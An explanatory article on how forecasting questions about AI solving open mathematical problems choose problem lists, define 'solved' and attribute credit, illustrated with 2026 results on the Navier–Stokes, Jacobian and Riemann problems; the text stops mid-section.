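# Will AI or a human solve an open mathematical problem first? How to choose a fair list of hard unsolved problems

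## What does it mean to ask whether AI will solve an open problem first?

On 14 August 2020, isinlor, a member of the forecasting site Metaculus, posted the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* About 230 volunteers have entered probabilities, which Metaculus will score once the outcome is known. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered a million dollars each in 2000. By the time isinlor posted the question, Grigori Perelman had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. The other six were still open problems, meaning precisely stated questions with no accepted answer.

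To write that title, isinlor had to choose a list of problems and define "solved" and "by AI". Other forecasters have chosen differently. Manifold's *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?*, on a prediction market where users bet play money, counts the Clay problems and every problem in two much larger collections. Definitions of "solved" also differ. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, while Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* requires only that most mathematicians accept the proof. A proof posted today might meet that standard long before a journal finished reviewing it.

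"By AI" is even less precise. The 2024 Metaculus question is about a system "operating independently". The Manifold question on 129 conjectures requires the AI to have done more than 90% of the work, and the question with the 2030 deadline depends on whether the AI found the decisive idea by itself. The same event could therefore resolve one of these questions as yes and another as no.

### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

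Most of the problems on such lists are conjectures. In Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a conjecture as an idea that some mathematicians believe but nobody has proved or disproved. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7 and 100 is 3 + 97. Testing more even numbers can never prove it, because there are infinitely many.

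A proof or a disproof can settle an open problem. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a proof as a chain of logical steps, each following from the last, that ends at the claim. A great proof can run to hundreds of pages and take months of explaining before experts trust it. A disproof may be much shorter, since a single counterexample, an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. But if the counterexample is an infinite family of objects, someone still has to prove that the whole family has the required properties, and that argument can be as long and deep as any other proof.

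Not all open problems have a yes-or-no answer. Some involve finding how large a quantity can get, and others involve constructing an object. For example, *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of unsolved problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes the problem of finding a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a particular group. Number theorists believe such a polynomial exists but have never managed to write one down. A statement can also turn out to be undecidable, meaning the accepted axioms neither prove nor refute it, which is why the 2024 Metaculus question includes the phrase "determine the undecidability".

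A Lean proof is written in the programming language Lean so that a computer can check every step. A small piece of code called the kernel does the checking, using basic logical axioms to make sure that the argument has no gaps. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The kernel is ordinary software, not a language model, so having a computer check an AI's proof is less circular than one might fear. But the kernel only checks that the code proves the formal statement at the top of the file. A person still has to read that statement and decide whether it matches what mathematicians meant by the problem.

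### The lists

The Millennium Prize Problems are the shortest list that forecasters use. The list consists of the Poincaré conjecture and six other problems: the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the Yang–Mills problem from quantum physics.

The Erdős problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in his papers and letters, often with cash prizes of $10 to several thousand dollars. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in early 2023. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Scientific American describes them as ranging from minor curiosities to central questions of number theory and combinatorics.

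Anyone can edit Wikipedia's list of conjectures, so the Manifold question uses the version from 1 August 2025, which had 129 open entries. Some of these are much better known than others. In September 2022, a Google Scholar search returned 2,440 results for the abc conjecture and 8 for the Agoh–Giuga conjecture. Richard Guy's book *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory* covers a single field. On the Open Problem Garden website, users post problems from many fields, each with a star rating for importance.

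Open problems make a useful milestone because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. AI had become very good at other hard maths problems by July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, and a model's training data may include those answers or similar ones. Any solution to an open problem also adds to what people know, and Epoch AI makes this argument for its own benchmark.

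A list of open problems rules out answers from memory only if the problems are really open. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Erdős problem number 333, which he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported checking 700 conjectures that Bloom's site marked as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, Quanta Magazine reports. This problem mostly affects obscure conjectures, since people would have noticed a solution to a Millennium problem.

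### Three different questions

Someone who asks whether AI will "get there first" may want to know when AI will solve its first problem from the list. The Metaculus question of 2024 and the Manifold question on Wikipedia's list both take this form. The answer depends heavily on the length of the list, because AI needs to solve only one problem, whichever happens to suit it. Human mathematicians affect the answer only by solving problems before AI does, which shortens the list.

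isinlor asked about a race instead: who solves the next one, a machine or a person? That depends on relative speed. Suppose, with invented figures, that people solve a problem from some long list every 20 years on average and AI solves one every 40 years, both working independently and at a steady pace. AI's chance of taking the next problem is its own rate divided by the two rates together, (1/40) ÷ (1/40 + 1/20), which comes to one in three. Now make both of them ten times faster. The chance is still one in three, but the average wait for AI's first solution has dropped from 40 years to 4. A forecaster could be quite right about the date and badly wrong about the race, or the reverse. A race over a handful of problems is also a noisy measure. One mathematician finishing a decade of private work would settle isinlor's question against AI, even if AI were a month away from solving the other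 five.

The question may instead be about what share of the problems on the list AI can solve. Answering it requires a denominator, the number of problems attempted. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team announced that its most capable agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, a figure that Quanta Magazine quotes. Any one of the nine would satisfy someone waiting for AI to solve its first Erdős problem, but together they are only about 2.5% of the problems attempted. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the same reason for keeping a fixed set of problems: the best AI results are impressive, but without a denominator it is hard to tell how common such results are among problems that mathematicians care about.

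Some forecasting questions combine these forms. Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* compares a public AI system's chance of solving a typical open conjecture in a fixed time with an unaided human's chance. This is still a contest between AI and people, but it concerns typical problems, and the next problem to be solved is seldom typical.

### What happened in 2026

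All three questions looked different by the end of 2026.

- 4 January: Barreto and Price, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, had a solution to Erdős Problem 728, on when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof.
- 20 May: OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.
- 19 July: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5.
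- 1 August: OpenAI announced ten more mathematical results from an unreleased model, three of them solutions to Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine.
- 8 September: OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the date given in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.
- October: OpenAI released several hundred results at once, an event that mathematicians now call "The Drop", according to the newsletter Understanding AI.
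- 20 November: Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in Lean.

In 1946 Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. A carefully scaled grid gives slightly more, n to the power 1 + C/log log n, where C is a constant and the added term shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many n, with at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, and Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014 (OpenAI, 2026).

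The points of a square grid correspond to Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with an infinite sequence of richer number systems from algebraic number theory, chosen to contain very many elements of size exactly 1, and projected the resulting high-dimensional lattices onto the plane. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), in which nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument, reports that the model produced the mathematics in one shot.

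Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, misunderstood the first report and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting to the idea that mathematicians might soon be obsolete, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had disproved it. He reasoned that a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to require a major new idea. Bloom was also a little less amazed once he heard that the result was a counterexample, and he suspects that most people who worked on the problem had been trying to prove the conjecture because Erdős believed it. Even so, Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

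The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to another using polynomials in the point's coordinates. The derivatives of such a map determine its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point. If another polynomial map undoes the first, the determinant must be a nonzero constant. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured the converse, that any polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) gives the history. Stephen Smale, a Fields medalist, put the conjecture on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

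Alpöge's counterexample fitted into one social media post. It moves the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that the result had already been checked in Lean by the time he woke up the next day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently verifies it in Isabelle, another proof-checking system.

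By September, van den Essen (2026), who had studied the conjecture since 1985, had worked out how a person could have found such a map with very elementary mathematics. His note, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, fits Lee's view in Monash Lens that the hard part was searching an enormous space of possible maps. Up to the end of July, one could still hold that AI's famous successes were all counterexamples and did not extend to proofs. The Riemann hypothesis made that view untenable in November.

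Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is in three dimensions, and the two-dimensional case is still open. This matters to forecasters because, under the Manifold rules for Wikipedia's list, a problem with several versions counts only if AI settles all of them or the strongest one. The strongest proof would cover every dimension, but the strongest refutation would be a counterexample in two dimensions, because it can be extended to any higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

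## What counts as a solution, and who decides?

Whoever writes a question about an open problem also has to choose a test for "solved". Four tests are common: a computer has checked the proof, specialists accept it, a journal has published it, or the Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded its prize.

A computer check is the fastest way to confirm a solution. A proof written in Lean can pass within hours of its completion, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's reputation or patience. Acceptance by specialists takes longer and has no official date, because it builds up as experts read a proof, lecture on it and use it in their own work. Journal publication has a date, but referees make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error eleven years later.

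Specialists may also accept a proof that its author never sends to a journal, as they did with Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. He posted it online in three papers between November 2002 and July 2003, and other mathematicians spent years filling in the details and published their own full accounts. By August 2006 the International Mathematical Union was confident enough in the proof to award him a Fields Medal, but the Clay Mathematics Institute did not award him its prize until March 2010. A forecasting question tied to the Clay prize would have resolved more than three years later than one tied to acceptance by specialists.

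### The Clay rules

The Clay prize is the strictest test because it includes both publication and acceptance. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a text dated 26 September 2018, the institute can award a prize only if a solution meets four conditions:

- A "Qualifying Outlet" has published it.
- At least two years have passed since that publication.
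- It has achieved general acceptance in the global mathematics community.
- It satisfactorily answers the questions in the problem's official description.

A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. It needs a named editorial board, an editor who knows the field well enough to choose a suitable referee, and a published refereeing process. The institute can relax these requirements if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. It doesn't approve journals in advance or accept solutions sent to it directly.

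To judge whether a solution has been accepted, the institute may consider the papers, conferences and awards that the solution has inspired. If it thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. The institute's deliberations normally stay secret for 50 years, and it does not have to explain its decisions.

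The two-year waiting period starts when the solution is published in a qualifying outlet, so an announcement on a company's website doesn't start it. A decision takes longer than two years because the committee begins work only after that period ends.

### How OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p = f, with ∇·u = 0

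Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (its internal friction), and f is any external force, such as gravity or stirring. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The open problem was whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth has to stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so the equations stop describing real fluids at a blow-up.

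Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem. It contains four statements, labelled A to D, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Under A and B, a fluid with no external force always stays smooth. Under C and D, a fluid can stop being smooth, possibly under a smooth external force. A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern a space that repeats periodically.

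OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the solution. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. They assigned all the open Millennium problems to groups of AI agents running on a new internal model, which had been in training since 28 August. Some groups received statements A and B, and others C and D. They also assigned some easier problems, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had found a blow-up for Euler with no external force.

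The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September. At the company's public prices, the computing for this problem would have cost about $6–10 million, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

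The 166-page paper *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (OpenAI, 2026) starts from a fluid at rest and defines f as the result of putting a chosen flow into the left side of the equation. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equation by definition this way. But if the flow blows up, f normally does too, and the official statement requires f to stay smooth. The hard part is to design a flow in which the separate terms on the left become infinite while their sum stays smooth.

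OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes an ever thinner column. The column's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2), where τ is the time left before the blow-up. Its height shrinks like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100, and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). Its volume is proportional to the radius squared times the height, so it shrinks like τ^(3/2 − h). Its kinetic energy is proportional to the volume times the speed squared, so it shrinks to zero like τ^(1/2 − 3h). The speed can therefore become infinite while the fluid's energy stays finite.

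The column must still join the calmer fluid around it. In the ring between them, the terms don't cancel, and keeping the flow going would require an infinite force. The proof therefore adds rapidly oscillating pulses to the ring. Each pulse draws energy from the surrounding flow, grows, and then dies away. The momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the missing force, and after further corrections only a smooth force remains. This proves statement C. Because the construction stays inside a bounded region, it also works in a repeating space, which proves D.

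### The problem as written and the problem experts had in mind

A and C could both be true, although they sound like opposites. Perhaps a fluid that nobody disturbs stays smooth forever, but a carefully designed push can make it blow up. OpenAI's proof is compatible with that possibility.

Most specialists cared about a fluid with no external force acting on it. They usually left the force term, f, out of the equations, assuming that it did not affect whether a blow-up could happen, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, said that the Clay problem was settled but "the most important problem is unsolved", as Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* On 17 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's blow-up disappears if the force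 is zero. Turning the result into an answer to the unforced question would therefore take a substantially new idea.

Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid disagrees that forces are a distraction. He told Howlett that all known fluids are subject to some external force, so it makes sense to include one. That is a good reason to study forced fluids in general, but a weaker defence of this particular force, which is unlike anything in nature. Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that it was solved.

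Forecasters have to go by the written version of the problem. Anyone who bet on the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem was betting on Fefferman's text, which has been public since 2000 and has always included statements C and D. The Clay rules support this. For most of the problems, the institute can give a small award instead of the full prize if someone finds a counterexample but the problem survives in a reworded form. That clause would suit a solution that exploits a loophole, but it doesn't apply to P versus NP or Navier–Stokes, where the institute evaluates a resolution in either direction by its standard procedure.

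### The rival work and the dispute over priority

Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa came up with the idea of using a force to cause a blow-up. They stacked infinitely many smooth layers of fluid motion so that the combination blew up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, according to Quanta Magazine. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, so the method did not meet the requirements of the Clay problem.

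Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, spent about a year extending this method with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 August 2026 they found a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by 22 August they had checked it in Lean. They posted it just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had not solved Navier–Stokes. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, on his blog What's new, that people now widely expected a forced blow-up to exist but that the pair had not quite reached it.

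Nobody claims to have proved the Navier–Stokes result before OpenAI, and OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge had the first result on the Euler equations with a force. The dispute is about whether OpenAI found its proof independently. Buckmaster says OpenAI focused on forcing only after hearing about his work, and he and Alpöge had kept their drafts in OpenAI's Codex. He also says OpenAI offered to credit him if he left out Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

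OpenAI admits that it began its effort because of the rumour. But it denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics team, told Scientific American that it had not used their prompts or proofs to prompt its models. The original announcement said that OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised user data had contributed to training its models. After an internal review, the company later ruled out any influence from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex, including through training, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

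Buckmaster describes his evidence as circumstantial. The forced route was unusual among human specialists, which makes the coincidence look suspicious. But OpenAI says it gave its agents all four official statements, two of which explicitly allow a force, so the agents may have got the idea from those.

Neither a computer check nor a referee's judgement that a proof is correct depends on where the ideas came from. But the Clay Mathematics Institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier, and it can include the people who published them in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are obvious candidates for such a share, and Buckmaster and Alpöge might be too, because of those 12 hours.

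On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced, in a 79-page paper, a blow-up with no external force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as stronger than OpenAI's result, and it would answer the question that Silvestre called the most important. It would also satisfy the Clay description a second time, because a force of zero is smooth. The paper depends on a file of numerical data that the pair did not release, so other people can't yet check one of the key steps. Even under the fastest of the four tests, a question about the unforced problem therefore couldn't be settled until that file is released.

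### Does the formal statement match the problem?

Lean checks the steps of a proof, but not whether its formal statement matches the original problem. For example, if the formal statement for the Navier–Stokes proof had omitted only the requirement that the force be smooth, the theorem would be almost trivial. One could choose any flow that blows up and calculate the force that makes the equation hold. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but it wouldn't solve the original problem.

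Less obvious errors can come from Lean's conventions. For example, dividing any number by zero in Lean gives zero. If someone copies a formula from a textbook and forgets to exclude division by zero, the formal version may be easier to prove than the original, or may be false only because of that case.

This is much less work than refereeing the whole proof, because a reader who trusts the kernel can skip the hundreds of pages of argument and check only the statement and the definitions it uses. For well-known problems, many of these definitions are already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so other people have tested them in their own work. After Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).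 The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

Obscure problems get less attention. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, of which 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that by November, people had found that some of OpenAI's Lean proofs had formal statements that didn't match the original problems or that rested on non-standard assumptions. A forecaster who counts every such proof as a solution without checking for these faults will count too many.

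The same trouble can arise before anyone uses Lean. Fefferman tried to write down what mathematicians wanted to know about fluids, but for many specialists his description didn't quite match. A Lean version of statement C can therefore be faithful to the official text and still miss the question Silvestre cares about.

### Partial results

One of the results in OpenAI's October release was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Both concern the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs where it equals zero), which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The zeros that matter are complex numbers whose first coordinate, called the real part, is between 0 and 1, so on a graph they lie in a vertical strip. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

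Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the edge of the strip that narrowed higher up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. It also covers a large family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. It excludes Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of these functions very close to 1, which mathematicians had spent decades trying to rule out.

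A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. The new theorem limits the formula's error to about x^(7/8), while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about x^(1/2). If x is 10^80, there are more than 10^77 primes below it, and the two limits are about 10^70 and 10^40, ignoring smaller factors.

Leech and colleagues call the result unprecedented. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, described it as "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. Many theorems that had assumed there were no zeros in this region no longer needed that assumption. The formal statement was nine lines long and used Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so it was unlikely to differ from the intended claim.

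But the answer to "Has AI proved the Riemann hypothesis?" was the same on 7 October as on 5 October. Under the Clay rules, too, only a complete solution is eligible for a prize. Someone who followed only the yes-or-no question would have seen no progress until Alpöge released his proof on 20 November.

A question could instead have asked for the smallest upper bound that mathematicians can prove on the real parts of the zeros. That bound was 1 before October and 7/8 afterwards, and proving the full hypothesis would lower it to 1/2. On this scale OpenAI's model covered a quarter of the distance, but that doesn't mean it overcame a quarter of the difficulty. If Calegari is right about what people expected, most of them thought that proving any bound below 1 would be about as hard as proving the full hypothesis. Many problems also have no natural scale of this kind.

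Leech and colleagues report that in the October release, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, or about 100 problems. Those 100 could count for nothing or for a great deal, depending on how the list divides problems into entries. If each special case had its own entry, solving it would count as a complete solution.

The rules give Navier–Stokes full marks for what many specialists regard as part of the answer, but give no marks to the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which specialists considered one of the great results in number theory.

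### When did the Navier–Stokes result count?

All four tests give different answers for OpenAI's proof of statement C.

| Test | Date |
|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | 6 September 2026, or 8 September, when OpenAI released the Lean version |
| Acceptance by specialists | About 22 September 2026 if they only have to believe the proof; not yet if they have to understand it |
| Journal publication | No date yet |
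| Clay award | At least two years after publication, so December 2028 at the very earliest |

The second date is the hardest to pin down. On 10 September, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". By 22 September, Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, had told NPR that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct because the Lean code had compiled. He added that the paper was "not written for humans". UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reported that, as of early December, people had still not verified the proof with the same confidence as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

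In the past this hardly mattered, because experts came to believe a proof by understanding it. With Lean, they can believe a proof is correct without understanding it. A question that depends on acceptance now has to specify whether it means belief or understanding, and September 2026 is a reasonable date only for belief.

Some mathematicians would set an even stricter standard. At a conference in Heidelberg on 15 September, Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, dismissed the announcement as "some kind of PR". He thinks the Millennium problems are meant to bring new understanding to many related questions, and that a long machine-made proof is unlikely to do so. Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medalist, who had joined OpenAI in July, complained that people were overlooking the main news, that AI had solved a Millennium problem. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* describes the exchange, which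 was about the value of a solution. Scholze's standard may well be right for mathematics, but it would make a very poor resolution criterion because nobody could say in advance what would satisfy it.

The Clay date in the table assumes that a journal publishes the paper in December 2026, which is hardly realistic for a 166-page proof that specialists find nearly unreadable. If the institute took as long as it did with Perelman, the award would come in January 2034, even though the agents found the proof in less than four days.

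### What the Clay Mathematics Institute has said

On 11 September 2026 the institute said that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", Hindustan Times reports. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the news agency Europa Press that these were exciting times for mathematics and that there was much to consider, according to Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026).

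The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made the question more pressing, because Alpöge is a person and could receive a prize. Bridson told the BBC that the institute had drawn up its rules "in a pre-AI era" and had not decided what to do, The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reported on 4 December. He added that any award would have to wait until formal verification was finished, according to International Business Times. The institute had not announced a decision on either problem by then.

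The 2018 rules don't mention AI. They allow the institute to give a prize to "any person", apart from certain insiders, or to divide it among several solvers. Solvers don't submit a claim. The institute chooses which published solutions to consider, whether or not their authors want the money, as Perelman's case showed. OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes, but the institute could still consider a solution that OpenAI published.

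The Clay Institute can also change its rules at any time. If it can't decide who deserves credit for a solution, it may award no prize for that problem. A forecasting question that depends on a Clay award could therefore stay open long after mathematicians agree that the problem is solved.

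## When does the credit belong to AI and not to a human?

Every AI result described so far also involved people, if only to pose the problem and check the answer. A forecasting question therefore needs an attribution rule for deciding whether a solution counts as the AI's. The rules in use give the same result in extreme cases but differ on mixed ones, such as when a mathematician plans a proof, gets stuck on one step for a year, and then gets that step from an AI model in an afternoon.

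Under Metaculus' 2024 question, a solution counts only if the AI system is "operating independently". That includes a system that someone gives a problem and then leaves alone, but not a chatbot that a mathematician consults along the way. The requirement is harder to apply when people contribute no mathematics but decide which of the AI's unfinished attempts get more computing time.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses a looser rule. It asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made up of several hundred experts and experienced forecasters, how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. According to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the assistance is substantial if five mathematicians who specialise in the field would agree that the AI's part is "original, important, and likely could not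 have been produced without the AI". The stuck mathematician's missing step could pass this test, but a literature search or proofreading couldn't. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster and one of LEAP's co-authors, called the wording highly subjective. The last condition is especially hard to judge because it has no time limit, and given a century, someone would probably have found the step without AI.

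Until September 2026, Epoch AI had only two labels for the solved problems in its benchmark. A problem counted as "solved by AI" if the AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and otherwise as solved by humans, so the stuck mathematician would have received all the credit. The newer label, "human + AI", is for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. Whether one step is enough to make AI instrumental is a matter of judgement.

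### How Epoch AI changed its labels

On 11 August 2026 Epoch AI marked its problem about a polynomial of degree 23 as solved by humans. The polynomial's symmetries are the rearrangements of its 23 roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them, and they must form the Mathieu group M23, which consists of 10,200,960 rearrangements. M23 is one of 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to no infinite family. According to Jackson (2026), *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q*, mathematicians solved the corresponding problem for the other 25 in the 1980s, but every attempt for M23 failed for nearly four decades.

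*The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes how six mathematicians, including Blake Jackson, solved this problem. The usual approach is to look for a certain kind of curve whose structure is built around the group. Group theory gives the number of such curves of each type. If there is exactly one of a type, it must have a description using only rational numbers, because the symmetries of the algebraic numbers have no other curve to exchange it with. A suitable polynomial then follows. For M23, the smallest count the team found was seven, so they used existing software to calculate all seven curves. The symmetries left one curve fixed, although one would expect them to mix all seven, and that curve gave the team their polynomial. They have no conceptual explanation for why it stayed fixed.

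The project began in May 2026 at a workshop on AI and number theory. The team used two Claude models and one version of ChatGPT to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out other approaches, devise computational strategies, check results and proofread. The team members wrote all the text themselves and verified the final polynomial without AI.

Epoch AI said that it relies heavily on what authors say about credit. One author said that "it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Another wrote that people clearly made some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI concluded that AI had not unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It isn't obvious what the core idea was, because the theory and the software already existed, and much of the achievement was deciding to calculate seven curves that offered little hope of success.

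The next day Epoch AI marked another problem, the Hadamard matrix of order 668, as solved by AI. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians have conjectured since 1893 that one exists for every size divisible by 4. They found one of size 428 in 2005, which left 668 as the smallest multiple of 4 with no known example.

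Alpöge announced the matrix on social media, along with others that filled every remaining gap up to size 2,000. Nechita (2026) reports in *New Hadamard matrices* that Alpöge described the work as "weekend fun" with two other people and "of course claude". Nechita begins the post by announcing that "humans have found" the matrix. Epoch AI called its label provisional and promised to change it if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to the core ideas.

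Judging by its published reasons, Epoch AI resolved doubt in favour of humans on 11 August and in favour of AI on 12 August. The difference may be due to how much each team had said about its work. The M23 team had described its collaboration at length, including the parts that people decided, while the Hadamard team had posted only a few words. A rule that relies on authors' accounts will tend to give AI more credit when the authors say less.

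On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced the "human + AI" label after people had solved several problems by actively directing AI over many rounds. These people would probably have failed without AI, but under the old labels, their solutions counted as human. For analyses that must choose between human and AI, Epoch AI suggests counting the new category as AI.

Nobody disputes that both problems are solved, but their current labels are less certain. Epoch AI said in September that it had moved several problems to the new category, without naming them in its changelog. M23 is an obvious candidate, and Hadamard 668 would be another if the three people did more than ask for a matrix. The August labels therefore show how Epoch AI applied its old policy, and either may have changed since.

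### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's 20 November announcement consisted of a four-page note and a link to Lean code. The note is the main evidence of how he and Claude divided the work. He has not released his prompts or said how much computing he used, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

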